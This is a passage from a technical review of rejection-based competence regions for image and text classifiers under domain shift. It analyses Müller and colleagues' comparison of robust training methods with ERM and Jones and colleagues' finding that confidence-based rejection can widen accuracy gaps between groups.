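Müller and colleagues give a short theoretical result about when accuracy in the region should match ID accuracy. Write A_OOD(α) and A_ID(α) for accuracy on the accepted OOD and ID inputs at threshold α, and A_OOD and A_ID for accuracy at full coverage. Proposition 3.1 concerns an admissible score, one for which accuracy in the region falls steadily as the threshold rises, and it has two parts:

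- Suppose there is a threshold α* such that, for every α ≤ α*, the ID and OOD data inside the region have the same support (the same set of possible inputs) and the classifier is equally accurate on both. Then A_OOD(α) ≥ A_ID for every α < α*.
- As α grows without limit, A_OOD(α) approaches A_OOD.

The second part is immediate, because a high enough threshold accepts everything. The proof of the first part fits on one line:

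A_OOD(α) = A_ID(α) ≥ A_ID

The equality holds by the assumption of equal accuracy. The inequality holds because accuracy on the accepted ID inputs falls towards A_ID as the threshold rises, so it is at least A_ID at every threshold. This step applies admissibility to the ID data as well as to the new domain. Shared support is needed only to ensure that some OOD inputs lie inside the region, since otherwise accuracy there would be undefined.

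The proposition's assumptions already include almost everything a user would want to know. Suppose ID accuracy is 90%, and accuracy on the accepted ID inputs is 94%. The conclusion is that accuracy on the accepted cartoons is at least 90%, but this follows from assuming that it is 94%. That amounts to assuming that a low score means the same thing on cartoons as on photos, which is the hard question under domain shift.

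Shared support is also doubtful for images, since a cartoon is unlikely to match a photograph pixel for pixel. The assumption makes more sense as a rough claim about features. Even if a suitable α* exists, nobody can find it without labelled data from the new domain, and nothing ensures that α₉₅ lies below it. Such an α* could also be so low that the region accepts hardly any inputs. The proposition is best read as describing the pattern one would hope to see, and only experiments can show whether that pattern appears at α₉₅.

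### Results at the 95% threshold

The table below gives OOD-Gain / ID-Gain / coverage for five of the nine scores, with gains in percentage points and coverage in per cent. Each number is a median over test domains and classifiers, so it pools ERM with the robust methods.

| Dataset | Deep-KNN | ViM | Softmax | Logit | GMM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 11 / 0 / 66 | 9 / 0 / 66 | 7 / −4 / 84 | 9 / −3 / 80 | 2 / −8 / 76 |
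| VLCS | 2 / −9 / 87 | 2 / −8 / 85 | 2 / −10 / 93 | 2 / −10 / 92 | 0 / −12 / 85 |
| Office-Home | 8 / −13 / 82 | 5 / −14 / 87 | 8 / −12 / 84 | 9 / −13 / 81 | 0 / −18 / 92 |
| Terra Incognita | 32 / −8 / 37 | 28 / −13 / 41 | 4 / −38 / 85 | 5 / −34 / 85 | 7 / −28 / 56 |
| DomainNet | 4 / −6 / 85 | 2 / −8 / 90 | 3 / −8 / 94 | 2 / −8 / 93 | −1 / −12 / 93 |
| SVIRO | 4 / 0 / 28 | 4 / 0 / 19 | 4 / 0 / 60 | 2 / 0 / 67 | 3 / 0 / 20 |

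Rejection usually improved accuracy, but the median accuracy in the region matched ID accuracy only on PACS (for Deep-KNN and ViM) and on SVIRO. For any single network, OOD-Gain minus ID-Gain equals A_ID − A_OOD, the accuracy lost at full coverage on the new domain. This identity need not hold exactly for medians, but it nearly does here. On Terra Incognita the loss is roughly 40 points, of which Deep-KNN recovers about 32 and softmax only 4.

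To achieve its gain on Terra Incognita, Deep-KNN rejects nearly two thirds of the images. Suppose a network is right on 500 of 1,000 images from a new camera. As a rough estimate from the median gains and coverages, Deep-KNN would accept 370 images, of which 303 would be right and 67 wrong. Softmax would accept 850, with 459 right and 391 wrong. An ecologist who wants a trustworthy count of animals would prefer Deep-KNN, but would have to label the other 630 images by hand.

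Müller and colleagues averaged the curves of accuracy against coverage over the classifiers for every domain of PACS and Terra Incognita. The curves for ViM and Logit were similar. Logit was slightly ahead on PACS, and neither was clearly better on Terra Incognita, so the curves don't show that feature-based scores order the images much better. ViM is more accurate than Logit at α₉₅ largely because it accepts fewer images there.

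Still, this is an advantage for anyone who must set the threshold on the training domains. They cannot know in advance that Logit needs a much stricter threshold on a new camera. With ViM, coverage falls there even if the threshold stays the same. A plausible reason is that most images from a new domain have features farther from the training features, but the network often still produces large logits for them.

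On SVIRO this caution is wasteful. The networks lost only about four points of accuracy on a new car model, so there was little to recover, yet median coverage was 28% for Deep-KNN and 19% for ViM. Softmax had the same median OOD-Gain with 60% coverage. Deep-KNN and ViM evidently scored images from a new car as unfamiliar, although the networks classified nearly all of them about as well as before.

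The density-based scores and PCA did badly almost everywhere. On DomainNet, the median OOD-Gain was −1 for Mahalanobis, GMM and PCA, so classifiers were slightly less accurate on the accepted images than on all images. This contradicts admissibility, under which accuracy should fall as the threshold rises from α₉₅ to accept everything. Müller and colleagues describe the scores as behaving fairly monotonically overall, which seems right for the feature-based and logit-based scores but too generous for these three. Mahalanobis and GMM may have done badly partly because both model the features with Gaussians. Sun and colleagues tested their own networks and found that the features within each class did not follow a Gaussian distribution.

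### Where the regions fail

The region is close to useless on some domains, which the medians don't show. One is LabelMe, a photo collection in VLCS. When it was the new domain, the region included about 98% of its images, but accuracy on them was about 27 points below ID accuracy. The threshold let in so many images that even a perfect ordering could hardly have helped, since removing 2% of the images can raise accuracy by at most about two points.

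Competence regions are supposed to prevent this kind of silent failure. LabelMe's photos apparently resemble the training photos closely enough to get low scores, so something other than unfamiliarity must make them difficult. For instance, a street scene might contain both a car and a person, and the dataset may count only one as correct. A score that measures familiarity would not detect this ambiguity.

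Results are even worse on quickdraw, the DomainNet domain of hasty line drawings. The 90% range of ID-Gain on DomainNet goes down to −50 points or lower for all nine scores, and quickdraw accounts for that end of the range. The drawings look nothing like photographs or paintings, yet Deep-KNN must have accepted the majority of them for most networks, since the 90% range of its coverage on DomainNet starts at 70%.

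Results also varied widely within Terra Incognita. Deep-KNN's coverage had a 90% range from 13% to 52%. Its median ID-Gain was −8, but values ranged from −36 to +4, so a developer who knew only the median could greatly overestimate the ID-Gain on a particular camera.

Even good ID-Gain figures need careful interpretation, because ID-Gain compares accuracy on the accepted OOD inputs with accuracy on all ID inputs, although the same threshold would also reject the hardest ID inputs. Suppose a classifier makes 50 errors on 1,000 ID images, and the threshold rejects 50 images, 30 of which are errors. Accuracy on the accepted ID images is then 930 out of 950, or 97.9%. If accuracy on the accepted OOD images is 95%, ID-Gain is zero, but the classifier is 2.9 points less accurate on them than on the accepted ID images.

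With 95% of ID images accepted, this difference can't exceed five points, so it hardly matters for a result like −38, but it does matter for the zeros on PACS. Those zeros mean that rejection made up for the accuracy lost on the new domain, which is a weaker condition than the equal accuracy that Proposition 3.1 assumes.

ID-Gain can also be positive for reasons unrelated to the score. On VLCS, the 90% range of ID-Gain for Deep-KNN reached +14, while that of OOD-Gain reached only +5. Rejection can't have produced most of the +14, so at least one of the four collections must be easier than the domains used for training.

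### Unknown classes

So far, every test image belonged to a class the network had learned. In use, a camera trap may also photograph a kind of animal that was not in the training data, and any class the classifier predicts will then be wrong. Müller and colleagues tested this on the 16 domains of PACS, VLCS, Office-Home and Terra Incognita. For each domain, they collected matching images of unknown classes, such as cartoons of things outside the seven PACS classes. They added these images to the test domain in shares from 0% to 25%, in steps of five percentage points.

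OOD-Gain should rise in this test if the score works. Suppose accuracy is 80% on all images and 90% in the competence region, and images from unknown classes then replace a quarter of the test images. Full-coverage accuracy drops to 60%. If the score rejects all the unknown images, accuracy in the region stays at 90% and OOD-Gain rises from 10 to 30 points. If the score accepts unknown images as often as known ones, accuracy in the region drops to 67.5% and OOD-Gain falls to 7.5 points.

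ViM and Deep-KNN gained clearly more than Softmax and Logit as the share of unknown images grew. Müller and colleagues checked this with a regression that accounted for similarities among results from the same dataset and domain. ViM and Deep-KNN had a higher OOD-Gain overall, and ViM's advantage grew significantly with the share of unknown images. Deep-KNN showed the same trend, but its results varied too much for the trend to be significant. The choice of classifier made no significant difference.

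Wang and colleagues suggest that logits are weaker here because the final layer compresses many features into a few logits, so some changes in the features don't affect any logit. If an unknown animal differs from a dog only in these ways, its logits would look like a dog's, but ViM's leftover term would still be large.

This is the study's clearest evidence for preferring feature-based scores, though it comes from the task they were designed for. Deep-KNN and ViM were competitive but not clearly better when all the classes were known.

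### A threshold that aims at ID accuracy

Because the 95% threshold often left accuracy below the ID level, Müller and colleagues tried to choose a threshold that would recover it. They used data from the training domains to learn the probability of an error at each value of the score:

s̃(x) = p_ID( f(x) ≠ y | s(x) )

They then accepted an input if this probability was at most 1 − A_ID. With an ID accuracy of 90%, for example, the region contains the inputs with an estimated error probability of 10% or less. Every accepted ID input is expected to be at least as likely to be classified correctly as the average ID input, so accuracy in the region should be at least A_ID on the training domains. It will usually be higher, because many accepted inputs have error probabilities far below the limit. That leaves some margin for a domain shift but lowers coverage.

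They forced the learned function to increase with the original score. This keeps the inputs in the same order, so the procedure amounts to picking a different threshold for the original score.

With ViM, accuracy under the new threshold was at least as high as ID accuracy in most cases, but coverage was small. Logit gave higher coverage, but its accuracy often fell below the ID level, notably on Terra Incognita. Accuracy on some domains remained well below the ID level with either score, and Müller and colleagues call the approach tentative. In the conclusion of his thesis, Müller still lists choosing a threshold that secures ID accuracy as an unsolved problem.

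The weakness of this approach is that it estimates error probabilities from the training domains. If 3% of images with a certain logit are misclassified at the old cameras but 30% at a new one, the estimate is too low by a factor of ten. This affects ViM less, probably because images from a new camera also tend to get higher scores, which puts many of them outside the competence region.

The rule's limit also depends on each network's ID accuracy. A network with 99% ID accuracy may accept only inputs with an estimated error probability of 1% or less, while one with 90% may go up to 10%. If a robust training method slightly lowers ID accuracy, its network gets a looser limit and may cover more of the new domain for that reason alone. The 95% threshold is better for comparing training methods because every network has to reject the same share of ID inputs.

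## The Heidelberg experiment: ERM against six robust methods inside the region

Müller and colleagues found no robust method that was consistently and significantly more accurate than ERM inside the competence region. They compared Fish, group DRO, SD, SagNet, Mixup and VREx with ERM on a ResNet, and set each network's threshold to accept 95% of the in-distribution validation images. Accuracy on all inputs was also similar across the methods, apart from one failed training run discussed below.

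Müller and colleagues word the result more strongly in some places than in others. In the abstract, they write that classifiers designed for robustness "do not outperform" ERM in the competence region. In the conclusion, they call the benefit of robust methods for "enlarged competence regions" questionable, and in the summary of his thesis, Müller describes the regions of standard classifiers as comparable to those of the robust methods. These last two statements are partly about the size of the regions, but the evidence on individual methods concerns accuracy.

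### Why they expected a better region

The result surprised Müller and colleagues because invariant features should make the competence region more valuable. With such features, a cartoon elephant would be close to the photographed elephants, so its distance score would be low and the classifier would probably label it correctly.

One of their measurements could have tested this idea fairly directly. They computed the AUROC separately for the images from the new domain that the classifier got right and for those it got wrong. The AUROC here is the probability that a random image from the group gets a higher incompetence score than a random ID image. Ideally it would be 0.5 or lower for the correctly classified images, because they should look no stranger than ID images, and 1 for the misclassified ones.

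No score came close to this ideal. ViM and Deep-KNN flagged many misclassified images but also many correctly classified ones, while the logit-based scores kept more of both. If robust training produced invariant features, the AUROC for correctly classified images should drop under ViM and Deep-KNN while the AUROC for misclassified images stays high. Müller and colleagues break these results down by score and dataset but not by training method.

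The six methods are also an odd sample for testing a claim about invariant features. Unlike CORAL, none of them penalises differences between the features of different domains, though SagNet comes close by making style less informative. A network can have equal losses on photos, art and sketches and still map each style to a separate region of feature space, and a cartoon may then be far from all three regions.

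Even methods that align features across the training domains may fail to align them in a new one, as Galstyan and colleagues found on Colored MNIST. The networks in the Heidelberg experiment may never have had invariant features, so the result doesn't show that such features are useless for competence regions.

### The comparison by method

The main evidence is a box plot of accuracy in the region, with one box for each method on each dataset. It leaves out SVIRO, one of the six datasets, and so covers 22 of the 32 test domains. Each box pools results across the dataset's test domains and apparently also across the incompetence scores.

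Pooling domains makes small differences very hard to see. With Deep-KNN on VLCS, median accuracy in the region was 13 points above ID accuracy when Caltech-101 was the new domain and 27 points below it when LabelMe was. On DomainNet, it ranged from 5 points above ID accuracy for real photographs to 48 points below for quickdraw. A box that spans 40 or 50 points looks much the same if every value in it rises by two points.

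Suppose ERM correctly classifies 95%, 90%, 60% and 55% of the accepted inputs in four domains, and a robust method correctly classifies 97%, 92%, 62% and 57%. Their box plots would overlap almost completely, even though the robust method is two percentage points more accurate in every domain. Subtracting ERM's accuracy from the robust method's for each domain and score would show this consistent advantage.

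Pooling the nine scores makes the comparison inside the region even less clear. Three of them, Mahalanobis, GMM and PCA, barely raised accuracy on most datasets. For these three, accuracy in the region is close to accuracy on all inputs, so their results mostly repeat the full-coverage comparison.

If a robust method such as group DRO had raised accuracy in the region by ten points on most domains, its boxes in the figure would be visibly higher than ERM's. The figure is therefore good evidence against an effect that large, but weak evidence about an effect of two or three points.

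### The regression

The nearest thing to a formal test is the regression that Müller and colleagues fitted to their experiment with unknown classes. They modelled OOD-Gain roughly as follows:

OOD-Gain = classifier + share of unknown images + score + interactions + dataset + test domain + noise

The interactions allow for the possibility that, say, SagNet benefits more from ViM than ERM does. Dataset and test domain are random factors, so each can shift the results of all classifiers up or down together. This accounts for the differences between easy and hard domains that make the box plot difficult to read. No term involving the classifier was significant, and Müller and colleagues took this to suggest that their results are largely independent of the classifier.

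A real difference could fail to reach significance here, because the regression covers only 16 domains. Suppose the difference in OOD-Gain between a robust method and ERM has a standard deviation of 6 points across domains. The average difference then has a standard error of 6/√16 = 1.5 points, and its 95% confidence interval extends about 3.2 points to either side. If the robust method's true advantage were 2 points, it would fail to reach significance about three times in four. The 6-point standard deviation is an assumption, but the spread among the nine classifiers within single domains suggests noise of about that size, at least for Deep-KNN.

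Showing that two methods are equivalent requires choosing a margin in advance, perhaps one point, and checking that the whole confidence interval lies inside it. In their main text, Müller and colleagues give neither effect sizes nor confidence intervals for the classifiers, so a reader can't make this check.

An omission from the regression favours their interpretation. Each of the 144 networks contributes results at six shares of unknown images and with several scores, and results from the same network resemble one another, but the random factors that Müller and colleagues list do not include the network. Ignoring this resemblance usually makes differences look more certain than they are, which should have made a significant classifier effect easier to find, yet they found none.

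The outcome variable is a second limitation. In their conclusion, Müller and colleagues refer to the lack of significant effects on accuracy in the region, but their regression models OOD-Gain, and equal gains need not mean equal accuracy. If rejection lifts ERM from 80% to 89% and a robust method from 84% to 93%, both gain 9 points, but the robust method's region is 4 points more accurate. The accuracies without rejection were similar in this study, so the distinction probably matters little overall, though OOD-Gain could easily hide a difference in accuracy of a point or two.

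Then there is the question of what the unknown images were. Müller and colleagues took them from other datasets:

| Test domains | Source of the unknown images | Examples of unknown classes |
|---|---|---|
| PACS | Matching styles in DomainNet | Alarm clock, ambulance, apple |
| Office-Home | Matching styles in DomainNet | Bread, butterfly, cake |
| VLCS | Photos in PACS | Elephant, giraffe, guitar |
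| Terra Incognita | Photos in PACS | Elephant, giraffe, horse |

An elephant photo from PACS differs from a camera-trap image in far more than the animal, and its lighting, framing and image quality could all reveal that it comes from another dataset. As the share of unknown images rises, OOD-Gain therefore depends more on telling the datasets apart and less on finding the classifier's errors among the classes it knows. A method like SagNet, which reduces reliance on style, might be at a disadvantage here. Only the results with no unknown images match the usual domain generalisation task, and they account for one sixth of the levels in the regression.

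### Default settings and single runs

Müller and colleagues trained the ERM ResNet and the six robust methods with the hyperparameters proposed in the DomainBed repository. This could hurt the robust methods more than ERM, because most of them have a setting that ERM lacks, such as the weight of a penalty. If the weight is too small, the method is nearly the same as ERM, and if it is too large, training can fail.

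This problem arose in practice with VREx on DomainNet. VREx failed to converge with the default settings, so its poor result there reflects those settings and is almost no evidence about competence regions. The failure doesn't affect the regression, because DomainNet was not among the 16 domains with added unknown classes.

Better tuning might not have changed the ranking, however, since ERM benefits from tuning too. *Domain Generalization (2025)* cites the finding that ERM++ beats both earlier ERM baselines and all recent leading methods on DomainBed. A fair comparison would give every method the same search budget, as Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz did, but it is hard to guess whether ERM or the robust methods would gain more from the extra tuning.

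The choice of checkpoint is another possible handicap. Müller and colleagues trained for up to 100 epochs (passes through the training data) on the four smaller datasets and up to 10 on DomainNet and SVIRO. They stopped when accuracy on the ID validation set no longer improved, and kept the network that was most accurate on that set. As the Colored MNIST results showed, this rule can discard the networks that would do best on a new domain. It may also pick networks whose features or probabilities make poor incompetence scores, because accuracy depends only on whether the top answer is right.

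But a developer without data from the new domain has few alternatives. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization (2024)* criticises the usual evaluation for possible leaks of information about the test data. Müller and colleagues avoided the most obvious leak, which would be choosing checkpoints on the test domain. Their comparison therefore reflects what a developer could achieve with off-the-shelf settings. This is arguably more useful to know than what the methods can do in principle, which the comparison may understate.

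A more basic weakness is that the experiment trained each classifier only once per test domain, for a total of 288 networks. Two runs of the same method can differ because of the random starting weights of the final layer or the order of the images. With only one run each, the experiment can't separate this random variation from a real interaction between method and domain.

ID-Gain tends to make classifiers with low ID accuracy look better than they are, but this matters little here because the comparison by method uses accuracy in the region, and ID accuracies were similar across the classifiers.

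### Coverage at the same accuracy

A robust method could match ERM's accuracy inside the region and still have a much larger region. To see how much room there is for this, write A for accuracy on all OOD inputs, A_in for accuracy on the accepted ones, A_out for accuracy on the rejected ones and c for coverage. Then

A = c · A_in + (1 − c) · A_out

Suppose two classifiers each have A = 75% and A_in = 90%. They are tied on both of the quantities that Müller and colleagues compare by method, and they also have the same OOD-Gain. Their coverage can still be very different:

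| | Classifier C | Classifier D |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all inputs | 75% | 75% |
| Accuracy on accepted inputs | 90% | 90% |
| Coverage | 50% | 75% |
| Accuracy on rejected inputs | 60% | 30% |
| Correct answers given, per 1,000 inputs | 450 | 675 |

D is far more useful because it mostly rejects inputs it would have got wrong. C rejects 300 correct answers per 1,000 inputs, while D rejects only 75. The two accuracies are consistent with any coverage from just above zero to 83%, where every rejected input is an error.

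Training methods could plausibly differ in this way, because each network gets its own threshold. For example, a cartoon might lie 0.40 from its nearest training image in two networks. If 95% of the ID validation images lie within 0.30 in the first network and within 0.45 in the second, the cartoon falls outside the first network's competence region but inside the second's. A training method that packs ID images more tightly together will tend to produce a lower threshold.

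Müller and colleagues don't report coverage by training method, and neither does Müller in the thesis chapter based on their paper. Their table of gains and coverage pools all nine classifiers. Their plots of accuracy against coverage show averages over the classifiers, and their results for thresholds between the 90th and 99th percentiles are medians over domains and classifiers. They show separate curves only for ERM.

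The experiment with learned thresholds comes closest to what is needed, since it sets a target accuracy and then measures coverage. But these results are also pooled over classifiers. They would be an imperfect match even if separated by method, because each network's target is its own ID accuracy, which it often misses on the new domain.

The detailed tables offer an indirect clue. They give results for each test domain and score, with a 90% range. Only the classifier varies within one domain and score, so the range shows how much the nine classifiers differ. The rows below are a selection.

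| New domain | Score | Range of OOD-Gain | Range of coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS, photo | Deep-KNN | 1 to 2 points | 93% to 96% |
| PACS, art | Deep-KNN | 8 to 14 points | 57% to 72% |
| PACS, sketch | ViM | 1 to 21 points | 35% to 86% |
| Office-Home, clip art | ViM | 6 to 15 points | 56% to 83% |
| Terra Incognita, camera L100 | Deep-KNN | 30 to 45 points | 16% to 41% |
| Terra Incognita, camera L46 | ViM | 20 to 55 points | 4% to 34% |
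| SVIRO, Tesla | Logit | −9 to 21 points | 26% to 72% |

On several domains, the size of the competence region depended heavily on the classifier. For camera L46, the smallest region contained about 40 of every 1,000 images and the largest about 340. The pooled results obscure these differences among the nine classifiers.

These ranges don't show that robust training was responsible. Three of the nine classifiers used ERM, two of them with transformer networks and their own hyperparameters, and the extremes could come from those. Each result is from a single run, so the differences could also be due to chance. And high coverage may have lowered a classifier's accuracy. On PACS sketches, the networks that accepted 86% of the images were probably among those that gained only a point or so, but the table lists the two ranges separately, so we can't confirm this.

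Müller and colleagues published their code, so the missing comparison would be fairly easy to run. For each domain and score, one would lower each network's threshold until its accuracy inside the region reached a chosen level, say 90%, and then compare each robust method's coverage with that of ERM. This would show whether robust training improves the score's ordering of the inputs, although it uses labels from the new domain.

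### Later work on rejection under shift

*Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts (2024)*, a later paper on a related problem, covers errors on familiar data and errors caused by shifts in a single framework for rejection. Its stated aim is to make "imperfect and unrobust classifiers" safe enough for uses such as medical diagnosis. It relies on the rejection rule instead of the training, which fits the Heidelberg finding that the choice of score mattered but the choice of classifier apparently did not.

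*Activate and Reject (2023)* instead trains the classifier to reject unknown classes. The classifier learns from one domain, such as the cartoons in PACS, and must then handle another, such as art, that also contains unknown classes. The paper observes that adding an extra output for "unknown" and training as usual does not make the classifier better at recognising these classes.

None of the six robust methods in the Heidelberg comparison has a term in its objective that rewards giving wrong answers a higher incompetence score than right ones. The methods are designed to reduce loss on new domains, so any improvement in how the scores rank right and wrong answers would be a by-product. The lack of a clear benefit therefore seems less surprising than Müller and colleagues thought.

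### How far the result goes

There is a strong case that robust training offers no usable benefit to a developer who works as Müller and colleagues did, taking a standard implementation, keeping its default settings, picking the checkpoint on ID data and accepting 95% of ID inputs. None of the six methods, which rest on different ideas, produced a clear gain in accuracy inside the region, and the full-coverage comparisons on DomainBed give little reason to expect one. Robust methods also add settings that can go wrong, as happened with VREx on DomainNet, so it seems fair to require evidence that they help before using them.

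The counterargument is that the experiment could not have revealed the most plausible kind of benefit. A method that matched ERM's accuracy but accepted 50% more inputs would have looked like a tie in the comparison by method, and a two-point advantage in accuracy would probably have gone unnoticed too. This is a practical concern because coverage differed widely between classifiers.

Both cases can be right because they concern different quantities. The study makes a large gain in accuracy at the 95% threshold unlikely for these methods and datasets. It provides almost no evidence on whether robust training enlarges the region at a given accuracy, and the published numbers don't support calling the regions comparable.

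## Group DRO against ERM when the data contain spurious correlations

Robust training has a clear advantage over ERM in one setting, where the training data contain a spurious correlation and the developer has labels showing which examples break it. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa et al., 2020) compares ERM in this setting with group DRO, which minimises the loss on the group where it is highest. The paper measures each group's accuracy as the classifier rejects more inputs. With ERM, rejection raised average accuracy but helped the least accurate group much less, and on one dataset it lowered that group's accuracy. With group DRO, rejection helped nearly every group.

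### Five datasets with misleading attributes

Each of the five datasets has an attribute that correlates with the label in the training data. Waterbirds, for example, consists of photos of birds pasted onto new backgrounds, so that most waterbirds appear over water and most landbirds over land. A classifier can do well on average by using the background, but it will fail on a duck in a forest. Each combination of label and attribute forms a group, so MultiNLI, which has three labels, has six groups, and the other datasets have four each.

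| Dataset | Task | Misleading attribute | Smallest group in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Blond hair or not, from photos of celebrities | Gender | 1,387 blond men out of 162,770 photos |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird | Water or land background | 56 waterbirds on land out of 4,795 photos |
| CheXpert-device | Fluid around the lung or not, from chest X-rays | Support device, such as a chest drain | 5,467 cases of fluid without a device out of 112,100 |
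| CivilComments | Toxic or non-toxic online comment | Mention of Christianity | 2,446 toxic comments with a mention out of 269,038 |
| MultiNLI | Whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither | Negation words such as "never" | 1,521 pairs with negation where it follows, out of 206,175 |

The smallest group usually had the lowest accuracy under ERM. The exception was MultiNLI, where the network did worst on neutral sentence pairs with a negation word, which were not the smallest group.

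The X-ray dataset shows why these groups can matter. Doctors treat fluid around the lung with a chest drain, so a network can learn to detect the drain instead of the fluid. It then misses patients who have fluid but no drain, who may not have been diagnosed yet. Jones and colleagues strengthened the correlation by selecting training images so that device and diagnosis agreed in 90% of them.

They accepted or rejected inputs by confidence. With two classes, if p is the probability of the predicted class, the confidence is

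c(x) = ½ log( p / (1 − p) )

A probability of 50% gives a confidence of 0, 90% gives about 1.1 and 99% about 2.3. This confidence ranks inputs in the same order as the softmax score, so both produce the same competence regions. The same threshold τ applies to every group, because the classifier isn't given a new input's group. Jones and colleagues varied τ and plotted each group's accuracy against average coverage. They found similar patterns with a confidence from Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off random parts of the network and measures how much the probability varies.

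### Rejection under ERM

Average accuracy rose on all five datasets as the ERM classifiers rejected more inputs, so the competence regions appeared to work when judged by that measure alone.

The results were very different for the worst group, meaning the one with the lowest accuracy at full coverage. On CelebA its accuracy fell as coverage fell, so the network's most confident answers about these photos were the most likely to be wrong. On Waterbirds, CheXpert-device and CivilComments its accuracy rose over some ranges of coverage and fell over others, with little overall gain except at low coverages, where few inputs remain and the estimates are noisy. On MultiNLI it rose steadily but slowly. As average coverage fell from 100% to 50%, the worst group's accuracy rose from 65% to 75%, while the next-worst group's rose from 77% to 95%. Rejection cut the next-worst group's error rate by about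 three quarters but the worst group's by less than a third, and the gap in accuracy grew from 12 percentage points to 20.

*Active Learning of Robust Models* (2026) explains that if a model has learned a spurious correlation, its uncertainty estimates depend on that correlation too, so it can be highly confident where it is wrong. A network that identifies landbirds by trees will be confident that a duck in a forest is a landbird. Its confidence score can't reveal the error because both come from the trees.

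### Margin distributions and Proposition 1

Jones and colleagues explain these patterns with the margin, which equals c(x) if the answer is right and −c(x) if it is wrong. A confident error therefore has a large negative margin. A threshold τ rejects every input whose margin lies between −τ and τ. If F(t) is the share of a group's inputs with a margin of at most t, the group's accuracy inside the region is

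A(τ) = (1 − F(τ)) / (1 − F(τ) + F(−τ))

The numerator is the share of inputs that are accepted and right, and F(−τ) is the share that are accepted and wrong.

Suppose the margins in each of three groups follow a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation 1, and we reject every input whose margin has an absolute value below 1.

| Mean margin | Accuracy with no rejection | Accepted and right | Accepted and wrong | Accuracy in the region |
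|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 50.0% | 2.3% | 96% |
| 0.25 | 60% | 22.7% | 10.6% | 68% |
| −0.25 | 40% | 10.6% | 22.7% | 32% |

The same threshold greatly helps the group with mean 1, helps the group with mean 0.25 somewhat less, and harms the group with mean −0.25. Most answers in that last group are wrong, and the wrong answers extend further from zero than the right ones, so rejecting the unsure answers leaves a higher share of errors.

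Proposition 1 generalises the example. It concerns margin distributions that are symmetric and left-log-concave, which means that the logarithm of F is concave to the left of the mean. Gaussian and uniform distributions qualify, and so do some distributions with two peaks. For any such distribution:

- If accuracy at full coverage is at least 50%, accuracy never falls as τ rises.
- If accuracy at full coverage is below 50%, accuracy never rises as τ rises.

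The proof compares how fast right and wrong answers disappear as τ increases. Let f be the density of the margins and F their cumulative distribution function. A small increase in τ removes a fraction of the right answers proportional to f(τ) / (1 − F(τ)) and a fraction of the wrong answers proportional to f(−τ) / F(−τ). Accuracy rises exactly when the wrong answers disappear at the faster rate. If the distribution is symmetric about a mean μ, the rate for right answers equals f(2μ − τ) / F(2μ − τ), so both rates are values of f/F, one at 2μ − τ and the other at −τ. For a Gaussian, f/F decreases everywhere. When μ is positive, −τ is the smaller point, so wrong answers disappear faster. When μ is negative, right answers disappear faster. The proof needs one more short step for distributions that are log-concave only to the left of the mean.

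A classifier can easily have an average accuracy above 50% and a worst-group accuracy below 50%, and rejection then raises the average but lowers the worst group's accuracy. This happened on CelebA, where the worst group's accuracy was below 50% at full coverage.

However, a group that starts above 50% accuracy does not always become more accurate as the threshold becomes stricter, because real margins are often not symmetric. On Waterbirds and CheXpert-device, the worst groups started above 50%, but their margins had a long tail of confident errors, and their accuracy rose and then fell. The proposition doesn't cover these cases, and Jones and colleagues do not settle why accuracy starts to fall.

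A recent experiment fits the 50% rule closely. In *The Margin Knows the Background*, Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026) tested three pretrained image-text matching networks on Waterbirds without further training. They classified each photo by comparing it with either the names of 200 bird species or just the words "waterbird" and "landbird". Accuracy was much higher with the species names. Their score was the gap between the two class logits, which, with two classes, ranks the photos in the same order as the confidence above. The table shows worst-group accuracy at three target coverages.

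| Network | Text | 90% coverage | 80% coverage | 70% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP | Species names | 69.4% | 71.9% | 76.0% |
| LAION CLIP | Species names | 70.0% | 74.3% | 78.6% |
| SigLIP | Species names | 93.3% | 94.7% | 96.5% |
| OpenAI CLIP | Two words | 42.8% | 41.1% | 39.2% |
| LAION CLIP | Two words | 27.0% | 23.3% | 21.4% |
| SigLIP | Two words | 48.8% | 47.7% | 47.3% |

Rejection raised accuracy in every worst group that started above 50% and lowered it in every one that started below 50%. Both halves of the table used the same images and the same image features from the networks, so higher accuracy in the worst group was enough to change whether rejection helped or hurt.

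### The group-agnostic reference

Rejection can raise a group's accuracy but still help that group less than others. Jones and colleagues measured this by comparing the classifier with a group-agnostic reference. At each threshold, the reference keeps the same number of correct and incorrect predictions as the classifier, but picks them at random from all the correct and all the incorrect predictions, regardless of group. The two therefore have the same average accuracy and coverage, and any difference between them comes from how rejection affects each group.

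A hypothetical classifier has 900 inputs in a majority group and 100 in a minority group. At some threshold, it keeps 80% of its correct answers and 40% of its incorrect ones.

| | Majority: right / wrong | Minority: right / wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No rejection | 855 / 45 (95%) | 60 / 40 (60%) |
| Accepted by the classifier | 696 / 10 (99%) | 36 / 24 (60%) |
| Accepted by the reference | 684 / 18 (97%) | 48 / 16 (75%) |

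Average accuracy rises from 91.5% to 95.6% for both the classifier and the reference. Accuracy on the minority group would have risen from 60% to 75% under the reference, but it stayed at 60% under the classifier, which rejected correct and incorrect minority predictions at the same rate.

The ERM classifiers fell well below the reference in the worst group, and even further below Jones and colleagues' "Robin Hood" reference. The Robin Hood reference has the same number of right and wrong answers but distributes them to make the gap between groups as small as possible. Neither reference can be used in practice, because both require the correct labels.

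The shortfall also appears in the newer networks. Sahoo and colleagues found that the worst group on Waterbirds had a clearly higher error rate than under the reference in five of six combinations of network and text. With OpenAI CLIP and species names, for instance, the error rate was 28.1%, compared with 22.7% under the reference. They found no clear shortfall on NICO++, a dataset of everyday objects in six contexts such as grass and water.

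Matching the reference is hard when accuracies differ a lot at full coverage. Consider the first few answers that a classifier rejects, those with margins near zero. About half are right and half are wrong, whatever the group. If 5% of a group's answers are wrong, rejecting errors that make up 1% of the group removes a fifth of its errors. If 40% are wrong, the same step removes only a fortieth. To keep pace with the reference, the worst group would need far more unsure answers than the others. Proposition 3 states this for groups that are all more than 50% accurate. Writing E for the error rate at full coverage and f(0) for the density of margins at zero, a classifier can match the reference at every threshold only if

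f_others(0) / f_worst(0) ≤ E_others / E_worst

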